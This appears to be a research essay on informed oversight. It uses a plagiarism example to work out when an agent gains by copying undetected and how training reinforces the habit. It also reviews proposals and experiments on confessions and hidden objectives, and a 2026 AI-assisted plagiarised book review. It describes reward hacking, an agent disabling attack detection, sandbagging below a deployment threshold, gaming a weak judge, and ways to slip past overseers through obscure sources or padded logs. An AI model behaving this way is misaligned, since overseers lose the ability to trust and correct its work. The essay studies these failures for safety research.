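- copied essay: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The overseer has judged the quality of both essays correctly, and 0.95 may be a fair estimate for essays in general. But if the user has no use for a copy, the honest essay is worth 0.6 and the copied one is worth nothing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. The overseer's score fails this test for such a user, because an agent that switches from honest writing to copying raises its score from 0.6 to 0.95 while the true value of its work falls from 0.6 to zero.

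Now suppose the overseer catches copied essays with probability d and gives them 0. Copying then earns (1 − d) × 0.855 on average, which equals 0.57 when d is one third. Below that detection rate copying pays, and above it honest writing does. The 0.95 applies to both essays and cancels out, so the break-even rate depends only on their quality:

break-even d = 1 − (honest quality / copied quality).

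The overseer would need to catch only 11% of copies if the agent could write honest essays of quality 0.8, but 67% if it could manage only 0.3. A weaker agent has more to gain from copying, even though it ought to be easier to oversee.

The break-even rate also depends on how the overseer scores honest essays and caught copies. If it wrongly rejects one honest essay in ten, honest writing earns only 0.513 and the break-even rate rises to 40%. If instead it gives a caught copy 0.3 for being a good read, the rate rises to 51%. Giving caught copies a negative score, as Saunders proposes, would lower the rate.

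Meeting the one-third target is much less demanding than searching the whole library. If an overseer recognises every source it sees, it could check each essay against a random 40% of the library, and copying would no longer raise the agent's expected reward. The overseer would have to pick a new 40% each time, because an agent could safely copy from any part it never checked. At the earlier price of $10,000 for a full search, this would still cost $4,000 per essay.

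### How copying becomes a habit

A training algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely, and this effect compounds over repeated rounds. In a simplified model, the agent has one weight for honest writing and another for copying, and it chooses each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each weight by e raised to the power of that strategy's average score.

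Suppose the agent copies 1% of the time at first, perhaps because it reproduces passages it has learned, and the overseer never notices. The odds of copying then grow by a factor of e^0.285, or about 1.33, each round.

| Round | Share of essays copied | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.573 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.612 | 0.511 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.784 | 0.149 |
| 30 | 98% | 0.850 | 0.011 |

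A developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress. Even an agent with no concept of an overseer would learn to copy more often, as long as it copied occasionally at the start and scored better when it did.

A commenter on Christiano's later post about designing rewards made a similar point about attacks on an overseer. An agent might be thinking about something unrelated to the overseer in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates its work. Training would then reinforce that way of thinking because it scores well. Another commenter replied that the training process would probably be much less clever than the agent, so the most worrying attacks would come from the agent itself. Copying takes very little cleverness, so this reply is not very reassuring in the plagiarism example.

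OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an early case of an agent learning the wrong habit in a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It scored 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race. Copying would be harder to notice than this circling, which was obvious to anyone watching the boat, because a reader of the copying agent's essays would see only better and better criticism.

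Once the agent has a habit of copying, the overseer may need a long time to reverse it. Suppose the overseer starts catching 40% of copies after round 30. Copying now earns 0.513, which is 0.057 less than honest writing. Copying's earlier advantage was five times as large, so reversing 30 rounds of training takes 150 rounds.

The detection rate may also change during training. Suppose half of the agent's sources are well known and half are obscure, and the overseer catches 60% of copies from the well-known ones but only 10% from the obscure ones. An agent that uses both halves equally gets caught 35% of the time, so copying seems worse than writing something original. But copying a well-known source earns an average reward of 0.34, while copying an obscure one earns 0.77. Training therefore discourages copying from well-known sources and reinforces copying from obscure ones, until the overseer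 catches only 10% of copies.

### Marking down what the overseer can't confirm

The copied essay still scores higher if the overseer gives less credit for originality it can't confirm. The overseer can't confirm the originality of either essay, so it has to multiply both scores by the same factor, c. The honest essay then scores 0.6c and the copied one 0.9c, which is 50% more for any c above zero.

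In the simplified model, a discount slows the spread of copying because it brings the two scores closer together. Many real training algorithms rescale the scores, which removes this delay. If the overseer sets c to zero, the agent scores no higher for copying or for writing a good essay than for handing in a blank page.

Trying to keep the scores accurate has the same effect as deliberately discounting them. Suppose the overseer learns that half of the essays it passes are copies and lowers its assumed probability that such an essay is original from 0.95 to 0.5. The new probability is accurate, but the agent still does better by copying.

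Christiano suggested comparing two outputs instead of scoring each one separately, because people's absolute ratings are noisy and inconsistent. Two agents would propose different actions, and each would earn a reward for how much better its action was than the other's. He expected the agents to at least avoid any action clearly worse than another they could think of. This doesn't help with plagiarism, because the overseer would still prefer the copied essay.

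A discount can work only if it falls more heavily on copies than on original essays. The overseer might treat high quality as a sign of copying, as a teacher does when a struggling student hands in a brilliant essay. Suppose it assumes a 95% chance of originality for essays of quality 0.6 but only 60% for essays of quality 0.9. Copying an essay of quality 0.9 then earns 0.54, less than the 0.57 for writing one of quality 0.6. However, an agent that learned to write original essays of quality 0.9 would also earn 0.54, so training would discourage it from improving. The agent could also copy an essay of quality 0.6 and earn 0.57, the same as if it had written one.

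### Is original art too trivial an example?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, questioned Christiano at length in the comments under the post about designing rewards. Dai began by saying he had never really understood why informed oversight mattered, because he didn't see why it was important for an AI system to create original art. He asked for an example with higher stakes.

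Christiano pointed to a newer example, in which an agent defends a computer system against attackers. An overseer could watch every bit that the agent sends and learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence can do enormous damage. When Dai asked why the agent would cause trouble on purpose, Christiano explained it in three steps:

1. The user gives the agent a high reward when there appears to have been no attack.
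2. The agent searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude that there was no attack.
3. It finds that it can disable the user's means of detecting attacks, and does this instead of preventing them.

He added that an agent rewarded for acquiring resources could similarly convince its user that they had plenty when they had almost none.

The rewards can be the same as in the essay example. If an agent can prevent 60% of attacks but hide 90% of them, hiding them makes the system look safer. But a user can tolerate a few copied essays while the overseer trains the agent to stop copying, whereas a single hidden attack might be a disaster. A detection rate just above break-even would discourage copying in the long run, but would be far too low to protect a network in the meantime.

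Dai's complaint about the stakes is fair, and the new security example answers it, but it also changes how the overseer works. Dai had assumed that Christiano's overseers gave high scores only to actions whose good consequences they could foresee. The overseer in the security example instead looks at what happened and rewards an apparent success. Christiano acknowledged that the discussion had mixed several proposals. A cautious overseer would produce less useful agents, and rewarding apparent success, the obvious way to make them more useful, could make them unsafe.

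The plagiarism example doesn't depend on this change, because the overseer scores the essay by reading it and never has to observe later results. This makes it a simpler illustration of the missing knowledge, even if it gives less reason to worry.

Dai also wondered whether informed oversight was just part of the problem of preventing rare, catastrophic failures. Plagiarism didn't seem to fit, since a copied painting isn't a catastrophe. Christiano replied that overseers need to know what the agent knows about an action for two purposes. The first is to reward good behaviour in ordinary training, which is the only purpose the plagiarism example illustrates. The second is adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where the agent would behave unacceptably and train it to behave better in them.

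### Low marks for actions the overseer doesn't understand

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but iterated amplification could raise that level later.

Christiano replied that the agent would then never take an action that works for reasons the overseer can't discover. Amplification might eventually produce an overseer that understands the action, but perhaps only once the agent was much more capable. By then there would be more sophisticated actions that worked for reasons the overseer still couldn't understand.

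Dai suggested that the overseer could approve an action after seeing that it worked, without knowing why. Christiano answered that this would bring back the original problem, since the agent might know that the result was worse than it looked.

He also doubted that an overseer could separate the actions it understands from those it doesn't. Any action has many consequences the overseer understands and may have many it doesn't. If an action is bad for a reason the overseer has missed, the overseer has no grounds for marking it down.

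This last reply is decisive for the copied essay. The overseer understands the essay and can explain why it is good, so a rule against puzzling work would leave its score unchanged. A stricter rule that penalized any essay whose originality the overseer can't confirm would also give nearly every honest essay a low score. Dai's suggestion is more promising when a dangerous action is also hard to understand.

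Dai's next objection is stronger. He had asked whether the overseer would face the same risks if it made the decisions itself. Christiano had replied that an overseer understands why its own sophisticated plans work, but he also accepted that overseers sometimes have to trust an action because similar actions have worked before.

Dai pointed out that people can mislead themselves in this way. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try various defences, find one that stops the alarms but not the attacks, and use it more and more because it seems to work. No AI agent is involved and nobody has tried to deceive them, but they learn a bad habit from a flawed measure of success, as the copying agent does. Dai was right that the risk isn't limited to overseeing an agent, but this doesn't give an overseer a better way to score one.

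### Giving the overseer the training data

Dai guessed that the agent's advantage might be a kind of memory, since it keeps what it has learned from all its past training while the overseer brings the same fixed knowledge to each new action. He suggested giving the overseer access to the training data, but suspected this might not be enough. Christiano agreed that access would help, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would use the data as effectively as the agent had.

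For plagiarism, Dai's suggestion is stronger than this reply implies. The overseer only has to catch a little more than a third of the copies, which doesn't require using the data as well as the agent does. In the 2026 PAN plagiarism task, a simple count of shared words placed 78% of the sources among the top 100 results. If the overseer matched that and recognised every source it retrieved, copying would earn 0.19 on average, a third of what honest writing earns.

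The suggestion helps less when the agent takes only ideas, which are harder to trace. It also helps less when the agent has learned a pattern from thousands of documents, because no single document reveals what the agent knows. Christiano was mostly concerned with this kind of knowledge.

### Imitation instead of reward

Dai also asked whether the problem would remain if the agent learned by imitation. The overseer would then write its own essays, and the agent would learn to write like the overseer. Nobody would score the agent's essays, so it would gain nothing by fooling a judge.

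Christiano agreed that an overseer could set a good training target without knowing what the agent knows. The overseer would still need that knowledge to check that the trained agent really pursued the target, because an agent with some other aim might imitate the overseer during training and behave differently later. He also thought that developers who gave up reinforcement learning would probably fall behind those who used it, unless it turned out to add nothing.

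Dai wasn't convinced. As he saw it, developers usually choose rewards over imitation for one of three reasons:

- they have nobody who can demonstrate the task;
- scoring an attempt is cheaper than demonstrating one;
- they want the agent to do better than its demonstrators.

None of these seemed to apply to Christiano's scheme, in which amplification is supposed to produce an overseer that can already do the task as well as the agent should learn to.

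Another participant replied that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less computing power than imitating the overseer directly. For example, an agent that can write only at quality 0.6 might do badly at imitating an essay of quality 0.9, but it could at least learn from scores which of its own essays was best.

The same participant warned that imitation can also pass on hidden faults. If the overseer searches through many possible solutions, it may pick one that looks good but isn't, and the agent will learn to reproduce it. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is a team that includes copies of the agent. One of those copies could contribute a reworked essay, and the human leading the team might present it as an original demonstration.

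Dai's objection still mostly holds for the plagiarism example. Imitation removes the reward for undetected copying, although the agent may still reproduce passages it has memorised. The exchange did not settle how much less capable the agent would be if developers relied on imitation.

### Seeing everything the agent sees

One participant then imagined an agent with a harmful goal searching through all possible plans for one that serves this goal, looks good to the overseer and has an ordinary explanation. The participant compared the agent to lobbyists and to spies in films.

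Dai thought training should get rid of such an agent, because a slightly different agent that cared more about the overseer's approval and less about the harmful goal would score higher. Continued training should therefore move the agent towards seeking approval alone. The participant agreed in theory but replied that, in practice, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best-scoring agent.

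Dai's argument has some force against an agent that gives up approval to pursue another goal. A copying agent gives up no approval, because copying earns it the most. The better training is at finding the highest-scoring behaviour, the more reliably it will turn an honest agent into a copying one.

Dai also objected to the comparison with lobbyists and spies. Politicians have less time than lobbyists to study an issue, and counterintelligence officers can't see most of what a spy has done. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The participant accepted that the analogy was imperfect and wasn't sure whether a more powerful overseer would be fooled. Their main worry was that nobody had a good argument for expecting a safe outcome.

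In the plagiarism example, access to the agent's library helps the overseer only if it raises the detection rate. If the overseer has time to compare the draft with only one text in a thousand, chosen at random, it catches about one copy in a thousand. Copying then earns 0.854 instead of 0.855. Dai's objection holds if the overseer can use its extra computing power to catch more than a third of the copies, including those from the most obscure sources.

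Researchers have also looked for ways to judge the process behind an output. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it wanted to know whether a model reaches its outputs "for the right reason", as well as whether they appear harmless. ARC, a research organisation that Christiano founded, includes a tool for making a similar distinction in its programme, but lists it as optional. With such a tool, the overseer could score the honest essay higher than the copied one without finding the source in the library.

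## Can the agent be made to reveal its sources?

In the plagiarism example, the agent knows one fact that the overseer lacks, the name of the forgotten essay. Christiano considered several ways of getting the agent to reveal it, and William Saunders added two more. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to report their own misconduct.

### Paying for a report

Under Christiano's suggestion that the agent submit a report with its essay, such as a list of sources, its reward would be

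reward = score + λ × informativeness.

Informativeness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the report helps the overseer judge the essay. The designers choose λ (lambda), which sets how much the report counts. Taylor and colleagues explain that the report should be as informative as possible, even when it ruins the essay's score, as an admission of plagiarism would.

Take the scores from the payoff example, 0.57 for an honest essay and 0.855 for a copied one, and suppose the agent has three options:

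- It writes an honest essay and lists what it read. The overseer can't confirm that the list is complete, so the informativeness is only 0.1 and the reward is 0.57 + 0.1λ.
- It copies the forgotten essay and submits an empty report, for a reward of 0.855.
- It stitches together passages from a dozen critics and cites every one. This patchwork is a poor essay and scores 0.05, but the overseer can check each item in the report. The informativeness is 1 and the reward is 0.05 + λ.

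| λ | Honest essay | Silent copy | Cited patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.855 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.855 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.855 | 3.05 |

Silent copying earns the most reward while λ is below about 0.8, and the patchwork earns the most above that. Honest writing would need λ above 2.85 to beat silent copying and below 0.58 to beat the patchwork, so it never earns the most. Saunders (2017), in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes a general form of this dilemma, in which the agent drifts either towards work that is easy to explain but not good, or towards work that looks good but has no explanation.

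The result depends on how little the honest agent has to report. If its report had an informativeness of 0.5, any λ between 0.57 and 1.04 would make honest writing the best choice. No λ does this unless the informativeness is above about 0.35. But an honest agent's report can't be that informative unless the overseer can confirm that the list is complete.

Without that confirmation, a copying agent can also earn more than it would with an empty report by submitting an innocent reading list that omits the forgotten essay. It then receives the same 0.1λ as the honest agent, so its total reward stays 0.285 higher whatever λ is.

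A list of sources also helps only with plagiarism, not with the cat pictures that may hide encrypted messages. Taylor and colleagues ask what form a report should take if the system might plagiarise, hide messages, or do something else that nobody has thought of. A form narrow enough for the overseer to check may have no place for the unforeseen offence, while a completely open form would leave the overseer unable to tell what the agent had omitted.

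### Looking at how the agent worked

The overseer might instead skip the report and read the agent's computation. Christiano was not convinced this would work in general. A neural network's computation is an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and training for high scores does nothing to make them readable. An overseer with excellent literary judgement may be no better than anyone else at finding evidence in them that the agent copied a forgotten essay.

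Christiano also considered training a second system to explain what the first one did. Like the overseer, this explainer didn't write the essay and has to reconstruct where the essay came from. Somebody also has to score its explanations. If it reports that the essay has no source, the overseer can't easily tell whether that is true, so training may reward the explainer for failing to find sources.

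*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to give the explainer the agent's knowledge. The explainer runs on the same model as the agent, with a small set of extra parameters that researchers can switch on and off. These parameters are off while the model writes its main answer and on when it reports on that answer. The explainer can therefore draw on whatever the model has memorised, possibly including the forgotten essay, and training it to be honest can't change how the model writes its main answer. Its explanations are still as hard to score as before.

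Christiano was mildly optimistic about a more modest kind of transparency, in which the overseer watches which documents the agent opens. Suppose the agent has to fetch texts from the library while it works, and it opens 40 of them. The overseer can compare the essay with all 40 for less than half a cent, while comparing it with the whole library would cost $10,000. A complete log would also let the overseer confirm an honest agent's report, which would make the report far more informative.

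This works only if the log records the source, and an agent that memorised the forgotten essay in training doesn't need to open it. An agent could also open 100,000 documents to hide the one it used, but checking them all would cost only $10, and the overseer could limit how many it opens. For an agent that looks things up, the log is probably the best of Christiano's ideas, because it doesn't require a new theory of how neural networks work.

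### An overseer that learns from each disclosure

The payment scheme fails partly because an agent that names its source loses the score for its essay. Saunders proposed removing that loss by having the overseer score the essay before reading the report, using only what it had learned from earlier reports. The overseer would then reward the report for any information it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

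With λ set at 0.5, a copying agent that names its source earns 0.855 for the essay and 0.5 for a fully informative report, for a total of 1.355. Silent copying earns 0.855 and honest writing earns 0.62. Copying with disclosure earns more than copying silently at any λ above zero, so the designers no longer have to find a value that balances two opposing incentives.

However, the trick works only once. If the agent submits a copy of the same essay again, the overseer recognises it and gives no reward, and the report contains nothing new. Saunders treats each essay as a separate episode, so the agent has no reason to hide the trick now in order to reuse it later. This holds only if the agent cares solely about its present reward and has not somehow acquired longer-term aims.

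How well this works depends on how much the overseer learns from each disclosure. Suppose 50,000 obscure essays would make good sources. If each disclosure exposes only one essay, the agent can copy 50,000 times while disclosing every source. But if the agent reveals that it has been taking essays from a defunct journal, the overseer can add the journal's 3,000 essays to its routine checks, at a cost of 30 cents per draft. About 17 such disclosures would cover all the sources. Saunders therefore says that explanations must be generalizable. He also suggests that the overseer could look for traces in the agent's computation that tend to accompany a trick the overseer has learned about.

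The cited patchwork raises the same issue. If the overseer counts every new list of critics as new information, the patchwork keeps earning a reward of 0.05 + λ. If the overseer rewards only new kinds of information, the patchwork stops earning that reward after the first few attempts.

Saunders acknowledged several weaknesses in the scheme. Training becomes harder, because the agent earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once and so gets little practice at giving it. The agent may also be able to use a trick before it can explain it, and nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. For a network that copies from memory, that period might be long, because reproducing a passage is much easier than identifying where it came from. The scheme also doesn't help with tricks that have no generalizable explanation.

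### Rare checks and enormous penalties

Saunders's other proposal doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. It sets the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detection. Saunders took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments must grow more severe as they become less certain. For plagiarism, the overseer would compare each essay with a few books chosen at random.

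Suppose the overseer checks one book in 10,000 and the penalty for a match is 10,000. A copied essay then earns, on average,

0.9999 × 0.855 − 0.0001 × 10,000 ≈ −0.15.

Honest writing still earns 0.57, so an agent that maximises its expected reward will not copy. With a library of 100 million books, the overseer makes 10,000 comparisons per essay, which cost $1. Without the penalty, the overseer would have to check at least a third of the library.

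Saunders also describes a gentler version that could replace the reward for reports. The overseer would impose the penalty only if a hint made the essay look worse than it already did with the agent's own report. An agent that named its source would therefore avoid the penalty and earn 0 for the essay, which is better than −0.15 but worse than writing honestly. Honest writing would earn the most without any λ.

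The difficulty in training is that the agent receives a penalty for only about one in 10,000 copied essays, or one in a million essays overall if it copies 1% of the time. A training run with 1,000 copied essays would have a 90% chance of containing no penalty. In that case, it would reinforce copying exactly as if the overseer had never checked.

A penalty, when it comes, is much larger than the other rewards, so the rewards for copied essays vary widely. Their standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is about 100, while the average rewards for copying and honest writing differ by only about 0.7. A critic who discussed the proposal with Saunders pointed out that the number of examples an agent needs grows with the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the square of the margin of error it can accept. To estimate the average reward for copying to within 0.7, the agent needs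 about 20,000 copied essays.

| Share of library checked | Penalty | Cost per essay | Copied essays needed | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $100 | about 200 | about $20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 | about 2,000 | about $20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $1 | about 20,000 | about $20,000 |

The total cost is the same in every row because checking less often makes each essay cheaper to score, but the agent then needs proportionately more essays to learn from the scores. The overseer also has to check honest essays, since it doesn't know which ones are copies. If 1% of the essays are copies, the total is about $2 million in every row.

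Saunders replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would never need to experience a penalty, because it could work out that copying would lower its expected reward. The critic objected that a reinforcement learning agent learns what to care about through training, so training must include some penalties.

Saunders then suggested showing the agent prepared examples of plagiarism with the correct negative rewards attached. The critic answered that the agent might learn to avoid only the particular methods in the examples. An agent trained on reworded essays, for instance, might stop rewording but still take ideas. Finally, Saunders suggested letting the agent ask how a given essay would be judged against a given book and use the answers in its calculations. He hadn't worked out the details, but the agent would not have to wait for a penalty that almost never comes.

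They also discussed raising the detection rate by choosing books more cleverly. A much more intelligent overseer could monitor the agent's use of the library or read parts of its memory. The critic noted that this brings back the original uncertainty about whether the overseer can understand how the agent works, although a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting plagiarism should be easier to achieve than a 90% chance. If the overseer had a reliable record of the books the agent consulted, it could read those books and would not need the penalty.

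### Honest essays that match an unknown book

A penalty of 10,000 is also dangerous for an honest agent. The agent can't read the whole library either, so it can never be sure that its essay doesn't resemble a book it hasn't seen. Each unseen book that the essay does resemble adds about 1 to the expected penalty, because the overseer has one chance in 10,000 of picking it.

Saunders imagines an agent choosing whether to write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. Suppose an essay on Shakespeare has a 10% chance of resembling earlier work and, when it does, matches four books on average. The expected penalty is 0.4, which lowers the essay's expected reward from 0.57 to 0.17. An essay on the blog post might be only half as good, but nobody else has written about the post, so the agent avoids the penalty and earns 0.285. The agent will therefore write about the blog post even if the user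 would much rather read about Shakespeare.

The effect is worse if the overseer already knows a matching book, because it then recognises the match whichever books it draws, and the agent receives the full penalty of 10,000. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of this would lower an honest agent's reward by 1 on average, which is more than its essay could earn.

The scheme can also reward concealment. An agent that is unsure whether its essay breaks the rules does better if any violation would be hard to find, so it may prefer work with sources that are especially hard to trace. Saunders would rather have the agent minimise the chance of breaking the rules at all. The overseer would therefore set each penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of catching that particular essay. The Shakespeare essay with four matches would then carry a penalty of 2,500 instead of 10,000, and an expected penalty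 of 1 instead of 4. But the overseer doesn't know how many matches exist, so it would have to estimate.

Under this refinement, an agent that expects to be wrongly accused of copying an obscure book might prefer to plagiarise as blatantly as possible, because plagiarism that is certain to be discovered carries the smallest penalty. Saunders thought this would at least be a safe failure, because the agent would do better still by submitting nothing, and blatant plagiarism is easy to notice.

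Saunders also proposed comparing each essay with a set of clearly acceptable essays, and penalising it only if it matches more books than they typically do. This would protect the honest Shakespeare critic, whose essay probably has no more accidental matches than other essays on Shakespeare. But it might also protect the copying agent in the plagiarism example, because a reworked essay may match only its forgotten source, while honest essays on a popular novel match several books by chance. Saunders recognised that a bad action could look safer than the reference set but thought it unlikely, though it seems quite likely when an agent plagiarises an obscure source.

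The remaining option is to penalise a match only when the agent's memory shows that it used the book. That would separate copying from coincidence, but the overseer would need to be able to read the agent's memory.

### A separate reward for confessing

Christiano also considered training the essay and the report on separate objectives, the essay only on its score and the report only on its informativeness. This removes λ, and the agent loses nothing by naming its source. But he found this inadequate too, because the part of the agent that writes the essay gains nothing from leaving its source recoverable. Training might therefore favour ways of copying that the reporting part can't describe.

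OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with essentially this arrangement. After a model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, which has to:

- list the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
- assess whether the answer followed each one;
- note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

A separate judge scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. An agent that copied would keep its reward of 0.855 and earn a further reward for admitting the copying.

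OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the chance that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. It would be a tenth if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but almost half if it misbehaved in only 10%.

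Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. The researchers found no deliberate omissions before confession training either. The training may therefore have made the model's confessions more thorough without making it more honest, since there was apparently little dishonesty to remove.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model given a newer version of the training with the untrained model. The trained model was much more likely to state that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction, whereas the untrained model often expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Performance appeared to decline in one test, which involved sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The instructions warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong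 answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. In the plagiarism example, the equivalent would be an agent that admits its essay resembles another but not that it worked from that essay.

Another experiment is more encouraging. A model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the text and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. Yet the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The judge could confirm a miscount once the model had pointed it out. An overseer of essays could likewise confirm copying once it had the title of the source.

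### When does confessing pay?

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. But if the model could also deceive the confession judge half the time, it would still do better to confess as long as the judge accepted true confessions more than half the time.

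We can apply this to the copied essay. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a true confession, and d the chance that it detects a false denial. Confessing pays better when

a > 1 − d.

If the overseer catches 40% of copies, the judge needs to accept only 60% of true confessions. If it catches one copy in a thousand, the judge has to accept more than 99.9% of them. That rate is realistic for a lightly reworded essay, since the judge can compare the two texts. It is much less realistic for a borrowed idea, because the judge may decide that the resemblance is slight and mark the confession as mistaken.

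A critic of the confession work made the same point about subtle cheating in general. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the cheating and a 5% chance of misunderstanding the confession, the model can expect a higher reward if it admits a few minor faults and leaves out the serious one. The critic suggested a bonus for the most serious fault a model accurately confesses. If an accepted confession of copying earned a reward of 1.1 and an accepted denial earned 1, confessing would earn 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 on average, and denying would earn 0.999.

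Another participant in that discussion proposed training on cases where the developers already know how the model could cheat. For plagiarism, developers could commission new essays, add them to the agent's library and set tasks that tempt the agent to copy them. The overseer would recognise every copy of a planted essay, so d would be close to 1 and the agent would never benefit from denying that it copied one. The developers would have to hope that the agent also confessed to copying from the rest of the library, but an agent that could recognise the planted essays might learn to confess only to copying those.

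Some evidence suggests that confession can carry over to quite different situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of them, and in all of them it then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it had to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

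When the researchers asked about a hidden objective, the original model always denied having one, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The original scored 0 and the trained model 0.98 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of cases a test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task. The model denied having a hidden objective more often when the researchers started with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

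The trained model was just as likely as before to carry out its hidden objective and to escape a monitor's notice. That objective was also written in its instructions, where the model could look it up. An agent that has acquired a habit of copying has no such text to consult. It might know which essay it used if it had just opened it, but it is less likely to know if it absorbed the essay in training.

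Researchers at Anthropic had less success when they trained a model to be honest inside a marked section of its output. They hoped it would tell the truth there even about things it lied about elsewhere. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in ordinary conversation, which raised its rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five tests. Confessions may have worked better for OpenAI partly because its tests put little pressure on the model to lie.

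### What a confession can't reach

An agent can't confess to copying it doesn't recognise, and the experiments suggest that a model confesses most reliably when it knows what it did wrong. Confession training is therefore best suited to an agent that deliberately reworks the forgotten essay and least suited to one that, like George Harrison, copies without realising it.

Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model has an advantage over an outside monitor because it has the same parameters as the model that wrote the answer and can draw on its internal activity, including reasoning that it never wrote down. But when they tested whether confessions helped a monitor detect the influence of a hint or a bias on an answer, the monitor in many cases did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. Detecting the influence of an earlier essay is more like this task than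 like spotting a broken instruction.

The confession's format also partly answers Taylor and colleagues' question about reports. The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, so the developers don't need to name each possible offence in advance. An agent asked for a novel essay should list novelty as a requirement and then assess whether its essay was novel. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer honestly about everything the developers ask and not mention a problem they never thought to ask about.

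Even if the agent confesses every time it copies, it will keep copying, because copying still earns the higher score. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. Suppose an agent copies three quarters of its essays and confesses to 95% of the copies. Out of 1,000 essays, a user who discards every essay with a confession keeps 288, of which 38 are copies. The user is much better off than with the full 1,000, of which 750 are copies, but most of the agent's work is useless.

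Deducting the confessed copying from the essay's score would restore the penalty for disclosure that the separate rewards removed, and the agent would again have a reason to stay silent. Saunders's learning overseer could avoid this by leaving the present score alone and using the confession to catch the next copy from the same journal or by the same method. The agent would then stop copying from the sources it could name, but it would still be rewarded for copying from any it could not name.

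## Has anything like it happened with real AI systems?

Skilled people have several times accepted an AI system's work as new, only for it to turn out to match an earlier source. None of these cases has every feature of Christiano's example. In particular, the published accounts describe no training reward for originality, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often such a reward would lead to copying. They are more useful for understanding how judges miss a source and how someone eventually finds it. The sources range from a review in a national newspaper to unpublished research.

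### A book review

Christiano's agent writes criticism, and so did the AI tool in a case from 2026. On 6 January, The New York Times published a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by Alex Preston, a novelist and freelance journalist. Somers reported in *New York Times Book Review Cuts Ties With Freelancer Who Used AI* (2026) that a reader noticed the review resembled one in The Guardian. Christobel Kent had written the Guardian review in August 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026).

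The overlap is obvious when the two texts are side by side. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes some of the matches that The Guardian found. Kent had written of "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", and Preston's review had "lazy, Machiavellian Stefano". Kent called the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston's review called it "a love song to a country of contradictions". Kavanagh (2026) reports in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* that the borrowing extended to full paragraphs.

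The Times questioned Preston and added an editors' note to the review on 30 March. Lee reproduces the note in *A clear violation*. Preston told the paper that an AI tool had put material from the Guardian review into his draft, and that he had failed to identify and remove it. In TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, he says he improperly used an AI editing tool on a draft he had written himself. The Times found no problems in his earlier reviews but stopped working with him.

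The tool's text passed checks by Preston and then his editors. They could tell whether the review was well written, but they didn't notice that parts of it were copied from someone else. As in Christiano's example, they didn't know the source, and once the reader supplied it, anyone could confirm the copying.

But this source was easy to find. If there were 50 reviews of the novel, a person checking one a minute, as assumed earlier, could have compared the draft with all of them in under an hour. An AI overseer could have done it for half a cent. A search for exact phrases would probably have been enough, because so much of Kent's wording survived. Even so, the editors' note came almost twelve weeks after publication.

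The case also lacks the incentive that the agent has in the example. Preston describes using the tool to edit a draft, not to write something original, and nobody has suggested that its developers rewarded it for novelty. It is unclear from the editors' note whether the tool had learned the Guardian review in training or found it online. Preston had the most to gain from a review that looked original, and by his account he didn't know what the tool had done.

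### Research proposals

Automated research systems come closer to the example because their users do ask for new ideas. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts review 81 research proposals written by a language model. The experts rated them as more novel than proposals written by people.

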